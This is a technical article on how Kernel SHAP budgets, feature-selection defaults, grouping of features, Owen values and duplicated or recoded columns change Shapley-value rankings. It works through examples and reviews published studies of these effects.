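A version for graphics processors from RAPIDS uses the same formula. Under this formula, each added column raises the budget by two coalitions but doubles the number of possible coalitions. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation for a wrapper around the SHAP package, notes that the number of features has only a slight effect on running time. That follows from the formula, and it means that extra features mainly reduce accuracy rather than speed.

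With 11 features, the default budget of 2,070 is enough for all 2,046 coalitions, so the explanation has no sampling error once the background data are fixed. With 12 features, the default budget covers about half of the coalitions, which introduces sampling error even if the model ignores the twelfth feature. In that case the exact values of the other eleven features do not change, but the software now estimates them, and two features with similar values may swap ranks.

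Further thresholds follow from the software's practice of covering the smallest and largest coalition sizes first. Under the scheme that Olsen and Jullum described for version 0.46.0, the default budget gives this coverage:

| Features | Default budget | Share of all coalitions | Sizes covered completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,070 | 100% | all |
| 12 | 2,072 | 51% | 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 |
| 20 | 2,088 | 0.2% | 1, 2, 18 and 19 |
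| 30 | 2,108 | 0.0002% | 1 and 29 |
| 278 | 2,604 | practically 0% | none |

By the same calculation, the set of two-player coalitions and their complements becomes incomplete at 22 features, and the set of single-player coalitions and their complements at 210. The error drops sharply when a growing budget completes another coalition size, so it should jump when a growing number of features makes a size incomplete.

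Other packages use different thresholds. By default, the R package *kernelshap* returns exact values, given the background data, for up to 8 features and combines exact calculation with paired sampling beyond that. Above 16 features, it lowers from 2 to 1 the setting that controls how many coalition sizes it covers in full. With ten features, two analysts using the same model and data could therefore get exact values from one package and estimates from the other.

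### The limit of ten nonzero values

Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP package has by default kept only ten features per explanation and set the other features' Shapley values to zero. It chooses the ten with a lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, then re-estimates their values without the penalty. The documentation mentions no exception for budgets that cover every coalition, so the limit presumably applies with 11 features too.

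Leaving one of eleven features out of the regression changes the values of the other ten, because the values must still sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference. If the regression covers every coalition, moving a given amount of credit worsens the fit equally whichever features are involved, so the best fit divides the omitted feature's value in equal shares among the remaining ten.

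Suppose one feature has an exact value of 0.050, another has −0.052, and the software drops a third with 0.030. The dropped value is split equally among the ten remaining features, so each rises by 0.003. The first two become 0.053 and −0.049, which reverses their order by absolute size. This kind of reversal requires contributions with opposite signs, because equal additions to all-positive values would leave their order unchanged. With sampled coalitions, the split is no longer exactly equal, and other reversals are possible.

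The effect on a global ranking can be larger. Suppose a model has 12 features. Feature A has a value of 0.03 in every row but never ranks in the top ten, while feature B has a value of 0.20 in one row out of ten and zero in the rest. With exact values, A has the higher mean absolute value, 0.03 against 0.02. With the ten-feature limit, A gets zero in every row and falls behind B.

Before version 0.47.0, the software by default selected features only when it had evaluated less than 20 percent of the coalitions. It chose them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a rule that weighs the fit of a regression against the number of coefficients. The default budget covers 25 percent of the coalitions at 13 features and 13 percent at 14, so selection began at 14 features.

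| Features | Default before 0.47.0 | Default since 0.47.0 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | no selection | room for every feature |
| 11 to 13 | no selection | ten features |
| 14 or more | selection by AIC | ten features |

An upgrade can therefore reorder a published list even if the model, the data and the analyst's code stay the same. Version 0.47.0 appeared on 5 March 2025, and its entry in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) does not list the new default. Seldon documents the older rule for its wrapper, where users can turn selection off by setting the option to 0 or False. When rankings differ between programs or versions, this setting is worth checking first.

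Combining thirty columns into ten groups leaves 1,022 coalitions, which the default budget covers completely, and ten groups need no feature selection. It hardly matters here whether the software counts columns or groups in the budget formula, because the formula's constant term of 2,048 is already enough.

Seldon describes the common case of a categorical variable stored as several columns of zeros and ones. The user can treat each variable as one player, or estimate a value for every column and then add up the values for each variable. Seldon presents the second option mainly as slower, but it is also harder to estimate accurately. Four variables with five columns each make 14 coalitions when grouped and over a million when separate, and the AIC selection may set some columns' values to zero before they are added. The two options can also give different answers even when both are computed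 exactly.

### Errors from 10 to 50 features

Measuring the error with many players requires exact values for comparison, and those are available only for models with a convenient structure. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, found such a structure in models that predict from similarity to the training rows. The similarity is a product with one factor per feature, and a missing feature's factor becomes 1, as if the row matched every training row perfectly on that feature:

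$$v(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \prod_{j \in S} k_j\bigl(x_j, x_j^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of training row $i$, and $k_j$ is the similarity on feature $j$. (These models are called kernel methods, but the name is unrelated to the Shapley kernel.) This value function uses no background data. Its product form lets the algorithm calculate all the exact Shapley values in time that grows with the square of the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature.

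The team simulated datasets with 10, 20, 30 and 50 independent features and an outcome that was a linear function of them plus noise. They trained a new support vector regression on each and compared the exact values with those from a regression on 200 to 100,000 paired coalitions, using the same value function for both. For each of 100 rows they divided every feature's error by the size of its exact value and added up the results. Dividing this sum by the number of features makes the cases easier to compare:

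| Features | Coalitions | Summed relative error | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 0.005 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 200 | above 9 | above 18% |
| 50 | 10,000 | above 1 | above 2% |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 0.05 | 0.1% |

The sum would grow fivefold from 10 to 50 features even if each feature's error stayed the same. After correcting for that, the error with 200 coalitions is at least 360 times as large with 50 features as with 10. In the running example with unused features, going from 10 to 50 players raised the standard error by only 26 percent.

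Several things besides player count explain the contrast. With 50 players, the regression needs at least 49 suitable pairs to have a unique solution, so 200 coalitions, or 100 pairs, are barely twice the minimum. The value function also becomes more complicated, because a product of 50 factors creates joint effects among up to 50 features. Under the marginal value function, a linear model has no joint effects, and Kernel SHAP would have recovered its Shapley values without sampling error. Each size also uses a new model with different exact values, and small exact values inflate the relative error.

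The last two rows are also odd because ten times as many coalitions should cut the error to about a third, but it fell to about a twentieth. The figures are therefore good evidence that a budget large enough for 10 features can fail badly for 50, but they are unreliable for predicting the error of other models. Mohammadi and colleagues did not measure how well the rankings agreed.

They came closer to doing so in another experiment with 50 features, only 17 of which affected the outcome. They counted how many of those 17 appeared among each method's 17 highest-ranked features. Three sampling-based methods, using 500 or 1,000 coalitions, found fewer of them as the outcome became a more complicated function, while the exact method was at least competitive throughout. However, the number of features stayed at 50. The sampling methods also used 100 background rows, while the exact method used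 its own rule for missing features, so part of the difference in results may come from the value function.

### An explanation with 278 features

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at rankings directly in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by explaining the same prediction repeatedly. One test used medical records on heart arrhythmia with 278 features. They trained a plain neural network and a transformer for tabular data, then explained 84 predictions from each model five times. Each explanation used 1,024 coalitions, a different set of 100 background rows, and the limit of ten nonzero values.

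They chose the background rows either at random or with a compression method meant to make them resemble the full training data. The results were similar for both:

| Comparison of the explanations of one prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Two runs rank different features first | 34 to 38% |
| The five runs do not all agree on the first feature | 52 to 55% |
| Two runs have different features in the top three | 78 to 84% |
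| Overlap of the two sets of ten features (Jaccard similarity) | 0.34 to 0.36 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.34 means that two lists of ten share about five features. Random lists from 278 features would share 0.36 on average, so the explanations contain a good deal of signal. But a reader of one explanation cannot tell which half of the list would reappear in another run. When the top three differed, between 64 and 78 percent of the cases involved a feature that was missing from the other run's ten. The selection step can thus drop a feature from the top three to zero when its estimate changes only modestly.

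A sample of 1,024 coalitions was small for 278 features. There are 556 coalitions that contain either one feature or all but one, and sampling from the Shapley kernel would place only about 166 of the 1,024 draws among them. Most features would therefore never appear alone or be the only one missing. The software's default would have been 2,604 coalitions, still fewer than ten per feature.

Hwang and colleagues say that their test does not isolate the effect of dimension. The background rows changed between runs along with the sampled coalitions, and each new background defines a slightly different game. On one of their ten-feature datasets, where the budget covered all coalitions, the top-ranked feature still differed in 43 percent of comparisons for the transformer with random backgrounds. Such instability therefore does not require as many features as the arrhythmia data has, though the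 large number probably makes it worse.

A smaller comparison in the same work comes closer to isolating the effect of coalition sampling, because it used the entire training set as background and so kept the value function the same between runs. On a diabetes dataset with 8 features and enough samples to cover every coalition, the share of comparisons with a changed top three rounded to zero. On German credit data with 16 features, the 1,024 coalitions sampled were under 2 percent of the total, and the top three still changed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons for the two neural networks. The datasets and models differ, but sampling error probably explains most of the remaining changes in the credit data.

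### Molecules with 2,048 features

Kernel SHAP estimates can agree closely with exact Shapley values even when there are very many features. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, trained classifiers to recognise compounds that act on ten proteins. The input was a fingerprint of 2,048 zeros and ones that record which small structural patterns a molecule contains. They explained each model with Kernel SHAP and with a method designed for that type of model.

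For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the alternative to Kernel SHAP was a version of Tree SHAP that calculates exact marginal values. Across all features, the two methods' values had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. At most 10 percent of the features accounted for 90 percent of the total attribution, so a few large values probably dominate the correlation. Because Pearson correlation compares magnitudes, it could be high even if the many tiny values were in almost random order.

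For support vector machines, Kernel SHAP agreed poorly with two exact methods built for particular similarity functions. The exact methods spread the credit much more widely, needing about 60 percent of the features to reach 90 percent of the total, compared with less than 20 percent for Kernel SHAP. Lamens and Bajorath suspect that coalition sampling causes much of Kernel SHAP's inconsistency.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the random forest results, where Kernel SHAP's estimates were very close to the exact values with the same 2,048 players. Different models may have different joint effects. But for the support vector machines, Kernel SHAP and the exact method were not estimating the same quantity, because the exact values are on a log-odds scale and the two methods treat missing features differently. A feature-selection step could also have contributed to Kernel SHAP's shorter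 lists. The study doesn't report the coalition budget, so it can't be compared with the number of players.

Lamens and Bajorath removed the features that each method ranked lowest and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy held up about equally well for all methods until roughly 2,000 features were gone. For finding a few dozen useful features, the methods were more alike than their values suggest. Retraining does not test the order within those few dozen, which would be a stricter comparison.

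### Rank agreement at different numbers of players

None of these studies measures how well rankings agree when the number of players changes but the model, value function and coalition budget stay fixed. Kropiunig and Sørensen's brain-scan comparison changed the value function along with the players. The results support the expectation that rankings become less reliable with more players, but they do not show how quickly.

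Such a rate would also depend on the measure of agreement. Two random rankings of $d$ players share $k^2/d$ of their top $k$ on average. For the top three, that is 2.25 with 4 players, 0.9 with 10 and 0.3 with 30. If the overlap fell from two to one as the number of players grew from 4 to 30, agreement would therefore have improved relative to chance. Kendall's τ averages zero for random rankings of any length, but a single swap of neighbours lowers it by 0.33 with 4 players and by 0.005 with 30. A long ranking with a dozen such swaps can therefore look more stable than a short one with a single harmless swap.

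An analyst could test the effect of adding features fairly easily by taking a model that uses four features, adding columns it ignores, and explaining the same rows with the same budget at 10, 20, 30 and 100 players. The exact values of the original features would stay the same, so the agreement among those four could be compared directly. To study groups, the analyst could sort one model's features into 4, 8, 12 and 16 groups and calculate the exact values each time, which takes at most 65,536 coalitions per row. The analyst should compare each estimate with the exact values for its own grouping, because regrouping can change the correct ranking.

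## Is a group's Shapley value the sum of its members' values?

A group's Shapley value usually differs from the sum of its members' values. The summed value scores a group by adding the Shapley values its members get as separate players. The group value is the Shapley value of the whole group as a single player, whose features are always known or missing together. Across all groups, both measures add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference, but they can rank the groups in opposite orders even when both are calculated exactly.

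Published rankings use both measures. Aas and colleagues ranked 12 groups of bank features by the sum of their members' Shapley values, while Kropiunig and Sørensen ranked 16 groups of brain measurements by each group's own Shapley value.

### The same groups in opposite orders

In the running example, $12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$ with a row of ones and a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley values are 4, 4 and 7. If group A contains $x_1$ and $x_2$ and group B contains $x_3$, summing the members' values gives 8 for A and 7 for B.

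With the groups as players, there are only four coalitions: $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(A) = 0$, $v(B) = 3$ and $v(N) = 15$. Group A adds 0 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 6. Group B adds 3 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 9.

| Measure | A = {$x_1$, $x_2$} | B = {$x_3$} | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed value | 8 | 7 | A |
| Group value | 6 | 9 | B |

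The model, row and baseline are the same, and there is no sampling error. Only the set of players differs.

The 12 units appear when the last of the three features becomes known. If the features are separate players, each comes last in a third of all orders, so the members of A are credited with the 12 units in two thirds of the orders. If A is one player, $x_3$ can no longer come between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This leaves four of the six orders, and $x_3$ comes last in two of them, so A is credited with the 12 units in only half.

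### Two ways to share a dividend

Dividends, the parts of $v$ that sets of features produce only jointly, give a general rule for when the two measures differ. The dividend of a set $T$ is

$$D(T) = v(T) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} D(R).$$

Each feature in $T$ gets an equal share of $D(T)$, so a group $G$ has the summed value

$$\Phi_{\text{sum}}(G) = \sum_{T} D(T)\,\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}.$$

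When groups are the players, all the features in $T$ are known only if every group that contains one of them is known. The dividend is then a joint effect of those groups, and by symmetry each gets an equal share. If $g(T)$ is the number of groups that $T$ touches, the group value is

$$\Phi_{\text{group}}(G) = \sum_{T:\,T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{D(T)}{g(T)}.$$

Subtracting one formula from the other gives

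$$\Phi_{\text{sum}}(G) - \Phi_{\text{group}}(G) = \sum_{T:\,T \cap G \neq \emptyset} D(T)\left[\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{1}{g(T)}\right].$$

Summing divides a dividend in proportion to how many of its features are in each group, while grouping divides it equally among the groups that contain any of its features. In the example, group A contains two of the three features behind the dividend of 12, so it gets 8 by summing and 6 by grouping. The features behind the dividend of 3 are all in B, so B gets all of it either way.

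The bracket is zero for a dividend inside one group. It is also zero for a dividend between two features in different groups, because both measures give each group half. The two measures therefore agree whenever every dividend between groups involves only two features. They can also agree in other cases, for example if a dividend involves one feature from each of three groups, or if several differences cancel.

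A group's Shapley value can differ greatly from the sum of its members' values when groups differ in size. If nine features in one group and one feature in another jointly produce a dividend, the larger group gets 90 percent of it when the features' values are summed, but 50 percent when each group is treated as a single player.

Under the marginal value function, dividends between features arise only from joint effects in the model. A group's Shapley value therefore equals the sum of its members' values for every partition if the model is linear, or if it is a boosted model whose trees each use at most two features.

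Economists have studied the similar question of whether two players gain by merging. Segal (2003) showed in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* that the answer depends on a third difference, which is how the joint effect of two players changes when another player is present. In the running example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no joint effect without $x_3$ and a joint effect of 12 with it. Merging them lowers their total from 8 to 6. With only three players, the third difference is the three-player dividend, and the merging pair loses one sixth of it.

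*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) arrived at the same counting rule for decision trees. It adapted the algorithm that computes exact marginal values so that the weights count groups instead of features. Suppose a tree reaches a leaf with value 12 only when all three features have their actual values. The original algorithm gives each feature a third of the 12, while the adapted version gives groups A and B half each.

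### Correlation creates larger dividends

Under the conditional value function, even a linear model can have dividends among three or more features. Suppose three features are always equal to each other, are 0 or 1 equally often, and the model returns $10x_1$. For a row of ones, the expected output is 5 when no feature is known and 10 when at least one is known.

Each feature alone has a dividend of 5. A second feature adds no information, so each pair has a dividend of −5 to cancel the double counting. The three pairs together cancel too much, so the three features jointly have a dividend of +5 to correct this. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one group and $x_3$ in another, the members' Shapley values sum to 3.33 and 1.67, but the group values are 2.5 each. Either group alone provides all the information, so treating the groups as players gives them equal credit.

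Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. Take three normally distributed features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, and a model that returns $x_1$. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected output is $\rho x_2$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both known, it is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}(x_2 + x_3),$$

which is smaller in size than the sum of the two separate predictions, because the features partly repeat each other. The three-feature dividend works out at

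$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+\rho}(x_2 + x_3).$$

The factor in front is 0.009 at a correlation of 0.1, 0.07 at 0.3, 0.29 at 0.7 and 0.43 at 0.9. Under the marginal value function, this dividend would be zero at every correlation.

### The groupShapley theorem and simulations

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two measures are equal under the conditional value function if two conditions hold:

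- The model is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group.
- The features in each group are independent of the features in every other group.

Learning a feature then affects only its own group's part of the output, so any set of features that spans more than one group has a dividend of zero. Each group's value is the change in its own function when all of its features become known. Under the marginal value function, the first condition is enough, because missing features are filled in without regard to their dependence on the known ones.

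The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jullum and colleagues used simulations to see what happens when they don't hold. They drew ten features from a normal distribution with correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, and split the features either into three groups of four, four and two or into five pairs. For 100 test rows, they calculated both measures from the true conditional distribution and averaged the absolute differences between them over the groups.

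They did this for linear models and for additive models built from cosines. Each type had a version without interactions, one with interactions within groups, and one with interactions between groups. They scaled every model to a standard deviation of 1 so that the differences would be comparable.

For the linear models, the two measures differed more as the correlation rose. Adding products of two features from different groups made no visible difference. Both results fit the dividend rule. Correlation creates dividends shared by three or more features, while a product of two features creates only a two-feature dividend when the features are independent.

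The differences were also larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that the summed values vary more when each group has more features. Another reason, based on the rule, is that the five groups are equal in size but the three are not. When a dividend involves all ten features, both measures split it equally among the five pairs. With groups of four, four and two features, summing splits it 40, 40 and 20 percent, while grouping gives each group a third.

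A further experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The two measures stayed close when the correlation between groups was low, even though the features within each group were strongly dependent. With three groups, any increase in the correlation between groups widened the gap, but with five pairs only a strong correlation did.

### A result that the rule does not predict

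The additive model with interactions between groups showed a large difference even at zero correlation, and higher correlations did not increase it further. This model adds seven terms of the form

$$h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b$$

to the cosines, and each term involves only two features. The dividend rule predicts no difference at zero correlation.

This check is not in the paper. It uses one term with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. With both features known, the term's value is $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value is $a = 1$ if only $a$ is known, $b = 2$ if only $b$ is known, and 0 if neither is known. The dividends are therefore 1 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 5 for the pair. Splitting the 5 equally gives 3.5 for $a$ and 4.5 for $b$, whether they are separate players or belong to two different groups. The same holds for other values of $a$ and $b$,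 for all seven terms and, by linearity, for the whole model, so the exact difference must be zero.

Monte Carlo error, the random error from estimating expected outputs with a limited number of draws, could have caused at least part of the reported difference. Jullum and colleagues used 1,000 draws for each expected output. They use this error to explain why the two measures differ slightly even when both conditions of the theorem hold, but they do not test whether it explains the result for this model.

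Monte Carlo error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a model whose output has a standard deviation of 1, the typical error with 1,000 draws is at most about 0.03 per coalition value. The model with the same kind of terms inside groups also used 1,000 draws and showed no such jump. The evaluated model may also have differed from the printed formula. Repeating the calculation with four times as many draws would help, since it should halve the Monte Carlo error. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that two-feature interactions make the measures disagree.

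### Groups in practice

Jullum and colleagues applied group Shapley values to a car insurance dataset with 10,302 customers and 23 features. They trained a random forest to predict whether a customer had made a claim, and sorted the features into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. Three groups form only eight coalitions, while 23 separate features form more than eight million.

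The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record raised the prediction considerably. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three earlier claims, the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised the prediction, while personal information lowered it. These explanations are easy to read and seem plausible. They do not show how much the choice of measure matters, because the team did not calculate summed values for the same customers.

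Grouping does not always remove the need for sampling. *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a workshop paper by Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, explains a model that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They reduced thousands of genes to 23 groups, but these still form over eight million coalitions, so they ran Kernel SHAP on a sample of 5,000. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) proves that the regression gives exact group values when it includes every coalition of groups. Each coalition's weight depends on the number of groups in it, not the number of features.

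### Owen values divide a group value among its members

A group value does not show which of the group's features matter. Owen values add this detail by applying the Shapley calculation again inside each group. In the running example, the two features in A split its group value of 6 equally, so each has an Owen value of 3, and $x_3$ keeps the whole 9 of group B.

A feature's Owen value is its average contribution over the orders in which each group's members become known consecutively. Each dividend is split equally among the groups whose features are involved, and each group's share is then split equally among its features that are involved. The dividend of 12 gives each group 6, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 3 each from their group's share.

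Owen values need more coalitions than group values but far fewer than ordinary Shapley values. To divide one group's value, the analyst has to combine every subset of its features with every combination of the other groups. For thirty features in five groups of six, dividing all five groups' values takes about 5,000 coalitions, compared with 32 for the group values.

Owen values can also rank individual features differently than Shapley values do, because a feature's share depends on its group. If the model were just $12x_1x_2x_3$, the three features would have identical roles and equal Shapley values of 4. The Owen values would be 3, 3 and 6, only because $x_3$ has a group to itself.

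### Which features or groups should count as equals?

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values, since they take longer to compute and are generally not Shapley values of the game between groups. Kwon and colleagues show that, for a given partition, the group value is the only measure that satisfies the four Shapley axioms for groups. In the model $12x_1x_2x_3$, groups A and B are interchangeable because neither produces anything without the other. The symmetry axiom therefore requires a value of 6 for each group, but summing the members' values gives 8 for A and 4 for B.

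This argument assumes that the groups are the right players. If the features are the players instead, symmetry requires equal shares for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and summing preserves those shares. The axioms support either measure, so the analyst first has to decide whether features or groups should count as equals.

Summed values have a practical advantage when the analyst is unsure how to group the features. A group's summed value stays the same however the other features are grouped. Its group value can change, as in the running example, where the group value of $x_1$ is 4 when all three features are separate and 6 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ form a group. When groups merge, the new group's summed value is the sum of the old ones. The analyst can therefore compute the feature-level values once and use them for any partition.

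### Stability when the model is retrained

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, argue for grouping because models that make nearly the same predictions can have very different marginal explanations. In one of their examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost identical, $x_3$ is independent of them, and all three have mean 0. The models

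$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3$$

then predict almost the same outcomes for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their marginal values are $(1+\alpha)x_1$, $(1-\alpha)x_2$ and $x_3$. For a row with values 1, 1 and 1.5, the ranking depends on $\alpha$:

| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

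So retraining could move $x_1$ from below $x_3$ to first place while barely changing the predictions. The group ranks above $x_3$ in both models.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if two models differ little on average over the real data, so do their conditional Shapley values. For marginal values, strong dependence between features can rule out any such guarantee. Grouping features restores the guarantee if the groups are independent of each other, because the marginal and conditional group values are then the same.

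In the linear example, summing works just as well as grouping. The measures can differ when the model has joint effects across groups. Take the earlier model $10x_1 + 6x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree, and a row of ones. Suppose the model also adds 100 in the impossible case $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$:

| Measure, marginal value function | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summed value, original model | 5 | 3 |
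| Summed value, with the extra term | 0.83 | 7.17 |
| Group value, either model | 5 | 3 |

The extra term reverses the ranking of the summed Shapley values but doesn't change the groups' own Shapley values. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one player, their feature values always come from the same case, so the model never receives the impossible combination.

This is a strong argument for group values when the marginal value function is used, but it depends on the partition. Real groups are seldom fully independent, though Miroshnikov and colleagues show that marginal and conditional group values are approximately equal when dependence between groups is weak. They form groups with a statistical measure that also detects non-linear dependence. In their workshop paper, Jullum and colleagues prefer groups with a practical meaning, because groups based on dependence can be hard to learn from. An insurer's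 "personal information" and "car information" make sense to a customer, but income and car value are probably correlated, so the stability guarantee may not apply to these groups.

### Consistency when the data are recorded differently

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows that the sum of the members' Shapley values can depend on how a lender records the same information. One lender counts payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Another counts all late payments and those more than three months late. Each pair of columns can be calculated from the other, and the two lenders' models give the same predictions.

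Chen and colleagues use a model whose output rises from almost 0 to almost 1 once any of several features is large enough. A borrower has no shorter late payments, 40 longer ones, and an income value of 20. In the first lender's data, the longer late payments and income are each enough to bring the output close to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of about 1/2. In the second lender's data, the total and the longer late payments are both 40. Each of these is enough, as is income, so each of the three gets about 1/3, and the summed value for late payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3. (The paper misprints the second row of data, but the result holds.) The value for late payments as a group is 1/2 in both cases, because it depends only on whether all the information about late payments is known.

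Summed values can also fall when a borrower's record gets worse. In another of their examples, the features are two measures of late payment, which raise the predicted risk, and a credit score, which lowers it:

$$f = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a baseline of zeros, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 4 while the other features stay at 2 lowers the summed value of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from about 1.33 to 1.17. The value of $x_1$ rises from 0.67 to 0.83, but the value of $x_2$ falls from 0.67 to 0.33 because $x_1$ can now outweigh the credit score without $x_2$. The group's value stays at about 1 because the prediction was already close to its maximum.

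Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal for a borrower in a public credit dataset. When one late payment moved from the 30-to-59-day category to the more serious 60-to-89-day category, the summed value for late payments fell, but the corresponding total of the Owen values did not. For the borrower's original record, both measures ranked late payments first among the groups, followed by card balances and income, though the value for late payments differed. A single borrower is little evidence of how often the two measures produce different rankings.

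An analyst can easily check this for a particular model. The coalitions needed for group values are among those needed for exact feature-level values, so a full calculation for ten features is enough to compute both. If Kernel SHAP sampled the feature-level coalitions instead, exact values for five groups require evaluating at most 30 more coalitions, since it has already evaluated the empty and full ones.

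## How does the ranking change when the same input is divided differently?

Dividing an input into different players can reorder its exact Shapley values even though the model's prediction stays the same. The set of players changes when someone adds a copy of a column, codes a category as several columns, or lays a finer grid over an image. Several studies have found that rankings changed on real data, but some also changed the model, the row, or the share of coalitions sampled.

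### A feature and its copy

Suppose that knowing feature B raises the expected output by 10, and knowing an independent feature A raises it by 6. Someone then adds a column C that always equals B. Under the conditional value function, B and C split the 10 equally, so each gets 5 and A moves into first place.

| Players | Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | either | 6 | 10 | not a player |
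| A, B and C | conditional | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | marginal, model ignores C | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| A, and B with C as one group | either | 6 | 10 for the group | |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, used such a copy to argue that conditional Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of players. They compare a model $f(a,b,c)$ with the two-feature model $f'(a,b) = f(a,b,b)$. The two models give the same prediction for every real row, but the attributions differ, and the change can also affect A. With two players, the value of A is

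$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(AB)-v(B)\bigr].$$

With the copy included, it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\bigl[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac23\bigl[v(AB)-v(B)\bigr].$$

The weights change because A now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders. This makes no difference in the first example, where A always adds 6, but it does when A and B have a joint effect. One example is the model $12\,x_A x_B$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. For a row of ones, neither feature alone changes the expected output, and both together raise it by 12, so each gets 6. With the copy, A gets 8 while B and C get 2 each. With nine identical columns in place of B, A would get 10.8 of the 12.

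In this case, the copies' values add up to 4, down from the original 6. The total can also rise. If either A or B alone is enough to raise the output by 12, each gets 6. When C is added as a copy of B, each of the three features gets 4, so B and C together get 8. Treating B and C as one player restores the original values in every case, because knowing both copies is the same as knowing one.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected characteristic and C is an innocuous column that matches it perfectly, a fairness audit that includes both columns can reach a different result from one that includes only B. In the first example, including C moves the protected characteristic from first place to a tie for second.

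### Replies to the redundancy argument

One option is to use the marginal value function, which gives 0 to any copy the model ignores, but the ranking then depends on which copy the model uses. In the earlier example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, retraining could move one of two nearly identical features into first place while barely changing the predictions.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how far the explanations of two models can differ. Under the conditional function, the models' coalition values can differ by at most the largest difference between their outputs on realistic inputs. The limit under the marginal function is the largest difference on any input, including impossible ones. Two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs are therefore guaranteed equal attributions only under the conditional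 function.

This weakness also lets people deliberately hide a model's discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic rows but behave differently on the unrealistic rows that Kernel SHAP creates. As a result, the explanations make the models look fair.

A second reply, from Frye and colleagues, drops the symmetry axiom. Their asymmetric Shapley values can be computed by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then C always comes after B and gets a value of zero. Kumar and colleagues say that the other features then keep the values they had without C. That is true for the additive example, but not in general if every permitted order has equal weight. For the model $12\,x_A x_B$, the permitted orders are ABC, BAC and BCA, which give A a value of 8 and B a value of 4, although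 both had 6 without C. Getting back to 6 and 6 requires the stricter rule that C must come immediately after B.

Asymmetric values also require causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider the values' sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation. When someone duplicates a column, neither copy causes the other.

*MinShap* (2026) addresses a different task, choosing which features to keep, and replaces the average over orders with a measure aimed at redundant features. It gives the example of a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no predictive information, yet their Shapley values are positive. If $X_1$ and the noise added at each step have a variance of 1, and features are credited with the variance they explain, the values for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0.33, 0.83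 and 1.83. The measure suits feature selection, but a model may still use a feature that adds nothing once the others are known, such as either copy of a duplicated column.

Grouping seems the best remedy for exact copies because it gives the same answer under both value functions and requires no causal knowledge. Near copies are harder to handle because the analyst has to decide how similar two columns must be to count as one player.

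### One category in several columns

Most models can't use a category such as "Paris" directly, so software usually converts it into columns of zeros and ones. One-hot coding creates a column for every category, while dummy coding leaves one category out. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out that such encoding changes the number of players, unlike re-expressing a continuous variable.

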